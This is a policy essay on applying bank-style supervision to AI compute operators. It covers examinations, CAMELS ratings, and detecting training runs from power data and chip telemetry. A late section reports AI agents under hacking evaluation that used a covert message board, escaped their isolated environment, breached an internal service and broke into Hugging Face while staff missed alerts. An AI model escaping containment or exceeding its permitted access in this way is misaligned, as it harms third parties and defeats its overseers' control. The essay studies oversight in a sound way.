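How often examiners look at an American bank depends mainly on its size. The traditional method is a full-scope examination, usually once a year, in which a team assesses the bank's finances and operations as of a single date. According to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015), the Federal Reserve still examines smaller banks this way but supervises the largest ones all year. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes federal and state examiners taking turns at state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve System with less than $10 billion in assets.

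When examinations are annual, a bank that starts making reckless loans a month after the examiners leave may have most of a year before they return. It still files regular financial reports, but these may not show the problem until borrowers stop paying.

### A year at a large bank

Eisenbach and his co-authors work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised 12 of the 16 financial companies that the Federal Reserve listed as the largest and most complex. They drew on discussions with New York Fed supervisors and on internal staffing records from 2014.

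At the start of each year, the team responsible for a bank drafts a supervision plan that identifies the bank's main risks and the subjects to study in depth. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and discusses the plan again twice during the year. The team tries to leave time for surprises and does not show the plan to the bank.

If a bank has lent heavily to the owners of office buildings, its examiners might put those loans near the top of the plan and follow them through the bank's internal reports, which arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. The examiners can ask for any report the bank produces, but they pay particular attention to those that senior managers and directors receive, which show what the decision-makers knew. If the property division's reports showed tenants leaving while the board's papers gave only total lending,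 the examiners would have found a problem with the bank's management as well as its loans. They receive far more material than they can read closely, so they mostly look for changes.

Examiners meet people at several levels of the bank. The head of the examination team talks to the chief executive and the board, financial analysts talk to the chief financial officer, and other specialists meet the managers of each business line. They ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" and often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

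If the examiners remain worried about the office loans, they can investigate in two ways. In *enhanced continuous monitoring*, they request extra data, hold longer meetings and test a limited number of transactions. A *targeted examination* can involve the same work but follows a formal procedure:

1. The examiners write to the bank to announce the examination and request information.
2. They set out the questions and the tests in an internal memo.
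3. They carry out the work and record their findings.
4. They present the results to the bank's managers at a closing meeting.
5. They send the bank a formal report.

A targeted examination can take much longer to start and finish than enhanced monitoring because officials review the work at each stage. Teams often prefer enhanced monitoring for that reason, although a formal examination does reserve staff time.

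In a *horizontal examination*, the Federal Reserve reviews one subject across several firms at once, so examiners can compare how each firm handles the same risk. Some of these reviews recur every year. The largest at the time covered capital planning at 31 firms, and the Federal Reserve could restrict a firm's dividends and share buybacks if it objected to the firm's capital plan.

At the end of the cycle, the team combines the year's work into a proposed rating from 1 to 5. Senior officials normally consider all the largest firms' ratings together to keep them consistent.

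Examiners spend less of this year on formal examinations than their title suggests. In 2014 the New York staff assigned to the largest firms did the work of about 190 full-time jobs. Horizontal reviews took 30 of these, other examinations 25, and enhanced monitoring 21. The remaining 113 went to routine monitoring and other work, some of it not supervisory.

### Four meanings of "continuous"

"Continuous" bank supervision can mean any of four arrangements. A government can adopt one without the others, and their costs differ greatly.

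*Continuous contact* means that reports and conversations go on throughout the year, but it does not require a separate team for each firm. At the end of 2014, New York had 32 supervisors for about 25 large foreign banks. Two or three people covered a bank with complex American operations, while one supervisor might cover several simpler banks.

*Dedicated supervision* means that some staff work mainly on one firm. In a revised version of their study, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) count between 8 and 21 people on the New York team for each of the largest firms, with an average of 12. Specialists in subjects such as credit and liquidity added nine more on average, for a typical total of about 21. Today's teams may be smaller. Tarullo cites a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

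*Resident supervision* means that officials have their desks at the firm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at American nuclear power plants. New York's bank examiners used to do the same, and in the decade before 2014 the teams at the largest firms spent about 90 per cent of their hours on site. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55 per cent. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that examiners could by then reach the banks' systems remotely, and that the New York Fed wanted its staff to share information and remain independent of the banks. The teams remained dedicated to their firms after they moved out.

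*Automated monitoring* means that software checks a stream of data as it arrives. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, uses software to search trading records for signs of market manipulation. This works when every firm reports the same events in the same format. A bank's internal reports are less uniform, and examiners often want to know why a manager made a decision.

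A compute authority could combine these arrangements differently from a bank supervisor. It might use software to track electricity use at every large site and assign dedicated teams only to the biggest operators. Resident inspectors would make the most sense where the authority was worried about people stealing or moving chips. A statute that called only for "continuous supervision" would leave the authority and the operators to argue over which of these arrangements Congress had meant.

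### Why examiners start with the bank's own controls

Examiners once concentrated on the quality of a bank's loans on the day of the examination. Loan quality reflected the bank's past decisions, and by the early 1990s new financial products were changing banks' risks too quickly for examiners to rely on it alone. According to Hirtle and colleagues, the Federal Reserve and the OCC formally announced in 1995 that they would assess how banks managed their risks.

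The Federal Reserve now holds each bank responsible for finding and controlling its own risks, and its examiners check whether the bank can do so. For the office loans, they would ask whether the bank limits its lending to landlords and who at the bank can override that limit. They would also ask how often the bank revalues the buildings and whether its internal auditors check any of this.

Woods says supervisors work this way because their resources are limited, and using a bank's own management and systems lets them catch more problems than they could find alone. Twenty examiners who each read ten loan files a day for 220 working days would get through 44,000 files, less than 5 per cent of the total at a bank with a million loans, and would have no time for anything else. Woods adds that Britain's Senior Managers Regime helps by bringing bank executives' incentives closer to those of the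 regulator.

Examiners still test some of the underlying facts. They check individual transactions during enhanced monitoring and often check more in a formal examination. The federal agencies also run a joint annual review of large loans shared by several banks. In 2015 it covered loans of at least $20 million shared by three or more supervised institutions. One review of a loan serves every bank that holds part of it, so the agencies can make sure the banks treat it consistently.

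Examining a bank's controls can miss problems because good procedures can rely on bad information. A strict limit on office lending does little to protect a bank that has overvalued the offices. Managers may also learn which documents satisfy examiners and produce them without changing how they lend.

This problem would be worse at first for a compute authority. Bank examiners have seen many lending booms and know which controls tended to fail, but nobody has comparable experience of which customer checks stop dangerous computing. An authority that only read an operator's vetting policy could not tell whether the policy worked. It would need to choose some customers at random and verify their identities itself, at least until it knew which policies it could trust.

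### Does more attention make banks safer?

Examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would be misleading. In the raw data, Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more examiner hours had more bad loans and more volatile earnings, presumably for this reason.

To get around this, the economists used differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries have hardly changed since the system began, although American banking has changed. In December 2014 the largest bank group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank of a given size can therefore be one of the most important in one district and a minor one in another.

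Economists expected each district's supervisors to concentrate on its biggest banks, and tested this with confidential records of how examiners spent their time from 2006 to 2014. Roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

They then matched each top-ranked bank with two banks that ranked lower in other districts but were similar on factors including size, complexity, share of local deposits and types of business. The sample contained 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks between 1991 and 2014. If the matched banks were otherwise alike, the extra supervision should explain the differences between them.

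The top-ranked banks were safer on several measures:

| Measure | Top-ranked banks compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Share of loans in serious arrears | About 25 per cent lower |
| Chance of a quarter with extremely high arrears | Less than half |
| Volatility of earnings | About 40 per cent lower |
| Profitability | No clear difference |
| Growth in assets and loans | No clear difference |

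Arrears differed most during industry downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. In a separate calculation, a 20 per cent increase in examiners' hours reduced the volatility of earnings by 9 to 10 per cent. This reduction is estimated to protect a bank from failure about as well as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

The evidence is stronger for steadier results than for fewer bad loans. When the economists controlled for conditions in each district, the top-ranked banks still had less volatile earnings and arrears. Their average arrears were also lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

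In the simple comparison, the top-ranked banks grew slightly faster than their matches, but after the district adjustment they grew about half a percentage point slower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that more examiner time slows growth, but they don't rule out a modest slowdown. Most of the earlier research that Hirtle and colleagues review linked tougher examiners to slower loan growth or stricter lending. Those studies measured how severe examiners were, which may have different effects from how much time they spend.

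The results could also arise because the biggest bank in a district has a more valuable business to protect, or faces weaker competition, and is more cautious for that reason. The economists got similar results when they also matched banks on recent profits, growth and stock-market value, but they accept that they cannot rule this explanation out. They also could not follow banks as they entered or left the top group, because too few did.

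Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Rezende and Wu (2014), whose work Hirtle and colleagues summarise, used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. They linked more frequent mandatory examinations to higher profits and lower loan losses. Two 2017 studies, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela and by Hagendorff, Lim and Armitage, suggest that banks became riskier and less profitable after a nearby supervisory office closed. These studies are useful because they examine a loss of supervision, although the local economy might have influenced an agency's decision to close an office.

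Nobody has shown exactly how the extra attention works. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that examiners may strengthen the position of a bank's risk managers, prompt it to invest in better data or pass on good practice from other banks. But the top-ranked banks were no more likely to mention a chief risk officer or a risk committee in their shareholder filings, and they did not receive significantly more written findings from examiners. Consumer credit was the only type of lending in which they did no better. Hirtle and colleagues think this may be because consumer lenders rely on credit scores, so examiners' judgement adds less.

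### Would the effect carry over to computing?

The study is a better guide to increasing supervision than to introducing it. Every bank in the sample already had a charter, capital rules and some examination, while compute operators would start with none of these. The study measured what happened when supervisors gave some banks more attention than others.

The study also leaves out the banks that most resemble hyperscalers, because the very largest banks could not be matched with a comparable bank ranked lower in another district. The biggest top-ranked bank left in the sample had just under $100 billion in assets. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about the teams of about 20 that supervise the largest banks, although those teams are the usual model for supervising AI companies.

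Bank supervision and compute supervision differ most in who bears the loss. Woods notes that a supervisor and a bank's executives partly share an interest in the bank's health. When an examiner persuades a bank to stop making bad loans, the bank also avoids losses, which may be why the safer banks in the study were no less profitable. A compute operator that turns away a suspicious customer loses the rent, while most of the benefit goes to people the customer might have harmed. Its managers would have more reason to resist, and the authority would need stronger penalties to get the same change.

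Borrowers miss payments every month, so bank examiners can learn which of their warnings were correct, and economists can compare thousands of observations. Hirtle and colleagues still could not study bank failures directly, because too few banks in their sample failed. Serious misuse of a computing cluster should be even rarer than bank failures, and an operator may never learn that it happened.

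A compute authority could produce some evidence of its own by testing whether extra examinations reduce a more common event, the misidentification of customers. It could choose half of the large data centres at random for extra examinations in the first year and give them to the rest in the second. At the end of the first year, independent investigators could check a sample of customers at every site and count how many the operator had misidentified. Random selection would avoid the main doubt about the bank research, because neither risk nor local importance would determine which sites received more attention. Because there are so few large operators, the authority would have to compare sites within each company as well as between companies. If a company improved its checks everywhere after one examination, the effect would look smaller than it was.

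## What an examiner could and could not see at a compute operator

Bank regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure, so they rely on the substitutes that Tarullo describes, mainly capital and *liquidity* (the cash and easily sold assets that a bank can use to cover withdrawals).

An authority for compute operators would need its own proxies for the risk of catastrophic misuse. It might measure the share of chips that an operator can account for, the share of capacity rented to customers whose owners the operator has verified, and the number of minutes the operator needs to cut off a customer. Bad figures on all three would worry any examiner, but the authority would have no record of past losses from which to judge how good the figures had to be.

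Capital also absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders' stake falls to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. The capital protects them even if no examiner saw the defaults coming.

No reserve held by a compute operator could do the same for a catastrophic misuse of its chips. Insurance could repay some of the money lost in a cyberattack, but it could not undo a mass poisoning that a model had helped plan. The substitutes could only help prevent harm, so nothing would absorb the harm if an examiner made a mistake.

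Tarullo notes that until the 1980s American agencies treated minimum capital ratios as guidelines. A bank that fell below one drew supervisors' attention but had not broken a rule. The first binding capital regulation came in 1985. A compute authority could begin the same way, using its figures to decide where to look more closely until it had enough evidence to set limits.

### What the operator's records contain

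Operators already keep many useful records to run their businesses. With legal access to them, an examiner could learn a good deal without reading any customer's data:

| Record | What an examiner could learn | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips there are, of what type and where | What the chips are doing |
| Power draw | How busy the machines are and, with a fast meter, the likely type of work | The purpose of the work |
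| Customer identity and payment | Who signed the contract and who pays | Whether the customer is a front for somebody else |
| Network traffic | Which addresses exchange data, when and how much | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
| Security controls | Whether locks and barriers between customers work when tested | Weaknesses that nobody has found |
| Staff access | Who can enter the building or control the machines | What an authorised person intends to do |
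| Incident logs | Which alarms went off and how staff responded | Events that set off no alarm |

An examiner can verify hardware records by walking through a data hall, counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the purchase invoices. Customer records are harder to verify because they depend more on the operator's own checks. Identification duties like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would strengthen those checks.

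Comparing records can also reveal mistakes or lies. Suppose an operator lists 20,000 chips and each needs 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the cooling. The site should draw at most about 28 megawatts. If it regularly draws 42, the operator may have 10,000 undeclared chips.

The idea that cloud companies could keep records for governments is a few years old. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues set out a framework for governing AI through computing power, and Heim and colleagues described compute providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). More recent research has tested how much a provider, or an outsider with a meter, can learn about a job without reading the customer's data.

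### Telling training from other work

*Workload classification* means inferring what type of job a machine is running from signs such as its power use. The most important distinction for AI is between *training*, which creates or changes a model, and *inference*, which runs a finished model to answer requests. A government that limits large training runs must be able to tell the two apart.

An examiner could not tell training from inference by total electricity use, because the two need comparable amounts of power. The pattern of use over time is more informative. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but a site's consumption can drop within seconds towards an idle level of 20 to 25 per cent and recover just as fast. Power use during inference varies irregularly.

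Training also has a faster rhythm. The chips calculate together and then exchange their results, using less power during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to find this rhythm in the power supply of a whole site:

1. A meter outside the operator's control takes at least two readings a second.
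2. Software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency.
3. The software looks for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece, and allows for gradual changes in speed as chips heat up or slow down.
4. If the rhythm is strong enough, the software reports training.

The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods when the site's main job was inference. These figures come from simulated power data, and the method has not yet been tested on a working data centre. Detection fell to 33 per cent when the meter took only one reading a second, so an authority could not rely on electricity bills.

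A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per period would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this number by combining evidence from many periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms in total.

Measurements closer to the chip can distinguish more types of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the signal is briefly quieter when the chip updates the model.

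This was a real measurement, but it covered only one chip, and a large site has tens of thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp say that an authority using such probes would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. That would be closer to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants than to the remote access that bank examiners now use.

Rahman and Tajdari avoided extra equipment by using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at recognising training, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest of the jobs they had disguised.

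Even on the full set of runs, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that were not training. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 100 of them are training. At the rates in the study, the classifier would catch about 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about three out of four alerts would be false. The operator could reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training jobs.

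An examiner would also have to decide whether to trust the readings. A cloud company monitoring its tenants usually can, because it controls the machines. A government monitoring the cloud company does not have that assurance, since the company's software collects the readings and could falsify them. Kimpson and colleagues raise the same objection to devices that monitor the traffic between chips. The authority can own the meter on the building, although that meter is less precise.

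### What classification leaves hidden

An examiner cannot tell from a training rhythm what a tenant is training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of requests, could produce a similar pattern. If a site is permitted to do small training runs, the examiner cannot tell from the rhythm alone whether it comes from a permitted run or a much larger one.

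The same problem applies to inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example that chip activity would look very similar whether a model was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The cybersecurity questions could be for anything from a student's homework to preparation for an attack.

An operator's records also contain little about what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models with different abilities if the developers use different data and methods. Developers have to test their models to find out, and a company that only rents out chips normally has no reason to run such tests.

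A customer may also divide its work among several providers, deliberately or because no single company has enough chips free. If it rents 5,000 chips from each of six operators, none of them sees that it is using 30,000. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that providers could still detect training that has been split up to stay below a reporting threshold, but add that this depends on each provider correctly classifying the jobs on its own machines.

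An authority that supervised all six could do better by comparing their customer lists and the timing of the jobs, much as the bank agencies jointly review large shared loans. The comparison would fail if the customer used different company names that nobody had traced to the same owner, or if some of the chips were in a country that did not cooperate.

### Tenants' right to privacy

Customers put trade secrets, medical records and private messages on rented computers, so they want the operator to see as little as possible. *Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but an operator can usually still record where encrypted traffic goes, when and in what volume. *Confidential computing* uses special hardware to stop even the operator's staff from reading data while the chips are processing it. Neither technique stops a meter from measuring the building's electricity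 use.

Contracts may also restrict when an operator can look at a customer's data. Congress could give examiners a right of access that overrides those contracts, but it could not make an operator hand over data that the operator cannot decrypt.

A bank examiner can usually find the information they want in the loan file, because a bank has to know a borrower's income, debts and collateral before it can lend sensibly. A cloud company can run a profitable business without knowing what its tenants compute, so a law that gave examiners access to everything the operator knows would reveal much less than the same law does at a bank.

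The authority could ask large tenants to declare their type of work and compare the declarations with the power readings. If a tenant declared inference but its meter showed the power pattern of training for a week, the examiner would have good reason to ask questions. Each large tenant would need its own meter, because a reading for the whole site does not identify which tenant is training. If a tenant declared training, the examiner would still have to rely on the tenant's account of what the model was meant to do.

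More detailed measurements would create privacy risks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. An authority that collected such signals from every chip would hold data worth stealing. A meter that measures thousands of machines together a few times a second should reveal far less, so the authority might reserve closer measurements for tenants it already had reason to suspect.

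### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as produce text. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the main dates:

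- **Around 26 May:** An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** A second alert led staff to a serious breach of an internal service, which they took offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.
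- **8 July:** Agents gained access to the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- **20 July:** After another alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably involved.

An examiner could have learned different things depending on which company they were watching. OpenAI ran the research environment itself but used a public cloud for part of it. At the cloud company, an examiner would have seen a well-known customer paying its bills and running AI models, as expected. Correctly classifying the work as model testing would not have helped, because that is a normal use of rented chips.

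The cloud company's traffic records might have shown connections to Hugging Face, but AI developers have ordinary reasons to use that site, and OpenAI was a customer. The connections would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents.

The agents also used an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Modal says a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that nobody breached Modal's own platform. OpenAI gives the same account. Identity checks would not have helped, because the agents never became Modal's customers. An examiner could have asked whether Modal warned customers who left applications open, but Modal allows customers to leave them open.

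An examiner with access to OpenAI's own incident logs would have had a much better chance of spotting the problem early. The June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the July alert came six days before. An annual examination would probably have missed both, but a weekly log review could have caught them in time.

Once the break-in had begun, even a daily report would have been too slow. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Only automatic controls, or staff watching at the time, could have stopped them.

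It's less certain that an examiner would have understood the early alerts. The staff on call knew the system well and still let the evaluation continue, but an examiner would have had no stake in finishing it and could have taken the matter to a senior manager. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

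Bank examiners routinely ask managers how they got comfortable with a decision, and that question would have been useful before OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but an examiner could have asked why the agents had attacked the internal service and what would happen if they found another way out. To answer well, someone would have had to read the messages.

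Reading the evidence takes time even after everyone knows something has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that staff found the link to the break-in through OpenAI's system logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Examiners who already knew the company's systems might have been quicker, but they would have needed similar expertise.

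### Judging controls instead of every job

A supporter of bank-style supervision could reply that examiners do not need to see every job, just as bank examiners judge a bank's controls without reading every loan file. Tarullo notes that Congress has told the banking agencies to set standards for internal controls, loan documentation, lending decisions and asset growth. A compute statute could require similar standards for customer checks, barriers between tenants, responses to alerts and capacity growth.

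Examiners could then test the controls without looking at a tenant's data. They could choose 20 alerts from the past three months and trace each one to the final decision, checking who made it and what that person knew. They could also ask staff to disconnect a dummy customer and time how long it took. At OpenAI, a review of alerts could have found the decision of 27 June. The examiners could then have asked who had the authority to stop the evaluation, without knowing anything about the agents' methods.

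The reply is weaker for a company that rents its chips to others. A bank examiner who doubts a lending policy can read some of the loan files to see whether the borrowers were creditworthy. An examiner at a neocloud could check whether the company had verified a tenant's owners and investigated suspicious traffic, but would often have no record of what the tenant had computed. To check that too, the authority would have to question the tenant, which for the largest training runs is usually an AI developer.

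## Supervisory ratings and how they might be adapted

American examiners condense what they learn about a bank's finances and controls into a confidential score, its *CAMELS rating*. The name comes from the six components they assess:

- *Capital adequacy*: whether the bank has enough shareholders' money to absorb unexpected losses
- *Asset quality*: how likely its loans and investments are to go bad
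- *Management*: how well the directors and executives identify and control risks
- *Earnings*: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the business
- *Liquidity*: whether the bank can pay what it owes on time
- *Sensitivity to market risk*: how much a change in interest rates, exchange rates or prices would hurt it

Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the whole bank a *composite rating* on the same scale. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state agencies agree on common standards, introduced the system in 1979 and added market risk as a component in 1996.

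A bank must do more than obey the rules to earn a good score. Examiners compare its capital with the risks it has taken, so it can hold more than the law requires and still get a 3 for capital.

### What the composite means

The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner's *Uniform Financial Institution Rating System (UFIRS) Composite and Component (CAMELS) Ratings* reproduces the current rating definitions. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records to count how often American commercial banks held each score between 2000 and 2023.

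| Composite | Meaning | Share of quarterly observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with minor weaknesses that the board can handle routinely | 32% |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with modest weaknesses | 57% |
| 3 | Weak enough to concern supervisors, but unlikely to fail | 7% |
| 4 | Seriously weak, and could fail if the problems continue | 2% |
| 5 | Critically weak, in need of immediate outside help and likely to fail | 1% |

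Examiners set the composite rating by judgment rather than by averaging the components. The Federal Reserve (1996) lets them give some components more weight, depending on the bank, and consider anything that significantly affects its soundness. Suppose a bank gets a 4 for asset quality and a 2 for every other component. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. But a bank with a composite of 2 should not normally have any component worse than 3, so the examiners would probably give this bank a composite of 3.

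An archived FDIC guide for bankers, *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, explains that Management counts heavily because poor oversight can affect every part of a bank. Asset quality also tends to get extra weight, because bad loans cause problems in other areas. Examiners can reasonably disagree about the composite rating. In one appeal that the OCC summarises, the reviewers agreed that a bank was in serious condition but changed its composite from 5 to 4.

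### What a poor rating triggers

Most of the consequences begin at a rating of 3. According to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a bank rated 3 or worse may struggle to get approval for an acquisition, lose access to faster processing of its applications, and face limits on opening branches in other states. A poor composite or Management score can also restrict what the bank's parent company may do.

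A poorly rated bank may also pay more for deposit insurance. Under the FDIC's *Assessments* rule, the FDIC bases an established small bank's premium on a statistical estimate of its chance of failing within three years. The composite rating sets a minimum or maximum rate, so a bank with good accounts but a bad rating cannot get the lowest premium.

Examiners also return sooner to troubled banks. The average gap between examinations was 415 days across all the banks Correia and colleagues studied, but 177 days for banks within a year of failure. A composite rating of 3 can lead to formal or informal enforcement, and a 4 usually leads to formal action.

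These consequences can spread to the bank's borrowers. The FFIEC cites research by Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found that banks increased their lending much more slowly after a downgrade. In an OCC working paper, Gaul and Jones (2021) report that lending contracts and unemployment rises in the quarters after more banks receive poor ratings. Some of that may have happened anyway, since examiners downgrade more banks when the economy is already weakening.

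### How well ratings predict failure

Ratings are good predictors of bank failure within about a year. Correia and colleagues had records of more than 200,000 examinations and about 550 failures. Banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 almost never failed within three years, while 6 per cent of those rated 4 and 30 per cent of those rated 5 did. In the last year before failure, 70 per cent of observations were rated 5 and only 7 per cent were rated 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which was rated 2 when it failed in 2023, was a rare exception.

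The economists also tested a model that used the ratings to predict which banks would fail within a year. It identified close to 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the other banks. Because so few banks fail, the wrongly flagged banks would far outnumber the failing ones. If 20 of 7,000 banks were going to fail, the model would catch about 18 and flag about 350 healthy ones. It would be acceptable for deciding which banks to examine next, but much too inaccurate for deciding which to close.

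The result partly reflects supervisors' own decisions. In a revised summary of the study, Correia and colleagues say that a bank usually fails because supervisors decide to close it, based on the capital shown in its accounts. Examiners influence those accounts by making troubled banks admit losses. A supervisor who gives a bank a 5 may therefore be predicting their own agency's actions.

Over longer periods, simple measures from a bank's accounts predict failure better than its rating does. Of the ratings that failed banks held in their last five years, 52 per cent were a 1 or 2.

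Ratings also become less reliable as they age. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) tested how well the ratings that 9,880 banks held at the end of 1987 predicted which of them failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They compared the ratings with a statistical model that used seven figures from each bank's public accounts, such as capital, overdue loans and income. If examiners had visited a bank within the previous two quarters, its rating was usually the better predictor. After that, the model usually was, because it could use new accounts every quarter.

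Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, asked how long the private information from an examination remained useful for judging a bank's current condition. They found that it lost all its value after six to twelve quarters, and sooner at troubled banks. A rating can therefore be less accurate than public accounts after six months and still give supervisors information that the accounts lack.

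Public accounts cannot replace examinations, because banks prepare the accounts and examiners correct them. Correia and colleagues found that a bank within a year of failure had a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported capital downwards in the quarter after an examination, and a 2 per cent chance of revising it upwards.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. It would keep the six components and the five scores but tie them more closely to *material financial risk*. The main changes are:

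- Examiners would no longer have an instruction to give Management "special consideration" in the composite.
- They could generally give a 3 or worse for Management only if poor risk management had created a material financial risk. Unreliable reporting, failure to protect assets and serious breaches of the law would be exceptions.
- They would stop scoring how well a bank had planned for the succession of its managers, and how it responded to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.
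- They could not give a composite of 4 or worse for weak risk management alone, unless the bank's finances had visibly deteriorated or it faced a material financial risk.
- Findings from specialist reviews, including those of computer systems and money-laundering controls, would count only if they affected the bank's finances, posed a material financial risk or revealed a serious breach of the law.

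In an earlier example, a bank's board saw only total lending while its property division knew that office tenants were leaving. Although the bank's borrowers are still paying, examiners today can give it a 3 for Management and lower its composite rating as a result. Under the proposal, they would first have to show that the board's ignorance had created a material financial risk. They might succeed if the office loans were large, but the bank could dispute what "material" means.

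The proposed CAMELS rule does not define "material financial risk". *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that this would cause problems.

The FFIEC does not appear to have adopted the revision yet. Comments closed on 17 August, and Newsroom America's list of FFIEC news up to 5 November 2026 includes the proposal but no final version. According to Debevoise, each agency would still have to build the changes into its own examinations. The OCC and the FDIC have already taken a similar approach to enforcement. Their August 2026 rule defines financial harm by reference to every CAMELS component except Management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026).

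### Does Management count too much?

Supporters of the change say that Management scores are too subjective and that examiners use them to punish the same fault twice. For example, if a bank ignores its own lending limits and makes bad loans, examiners lower its asset quality score because of the loans and its Management score because the managers allowed them. If Management also carries extra weight in the composite, the same fault counts against the bank a third time.

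ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports that Comptroller Gould supports the direction of the proposal but thinks it does too little about this double counting. FDIC chairman Travis Hill wants ratings to depend less on how a bank manages risk and more on what materially affects its finances. BPI, a lobby group for large banks, asks for objective factors and no overlap between components in *Shifting Sands in Supervision*.

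The agencies' own data lend some support to the complaint. In ratings from 2000 to 2025, the agencies found that Management had influenced the composite more than any other component, especially in recent years. Brendan Clegg, a lawyer who used to work at the OCC, says he has seen cases where Management had undue weight, according to Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*. But the data cannot show how much weight Management should have, because accurate ratings would follow the same pattern if poor managers are the main threat to a bank.

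The case against the change is that examiners can see bad management before it loses any money. Once a weakness has damaged capital or earnings, the scores for those components will reflect it anyway, and the Management score will add little. The FFIEC also asks whether Management should only rarely get a poor score when every other component is satisfactory. That could make the score less useful, because those are the cases in which it might give an early warning.

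The evidence that the Management score gives early warning is incomplete. Gaul and Jones found that Management scores from 1984 to 2020 helped predict banks' later performance and risk, but this does not establish that Management worsens before the other components. At the failing banks that Correia and colleagues studied, all the component scores worsened, most often those for capital, asset quality and earnings.

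Tying the ratings more closely to banks' finances would also make them overlap more with already public information. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) explains about 70 per cent of the variation in ratings using public data from reports by banks' parent companies. Some of the remaining variation presumably reflects what examiners learn inside the bank, and some reflects inconsistency between examiners. A rule that limited examiners' judgment would reduce both kinds of variation.

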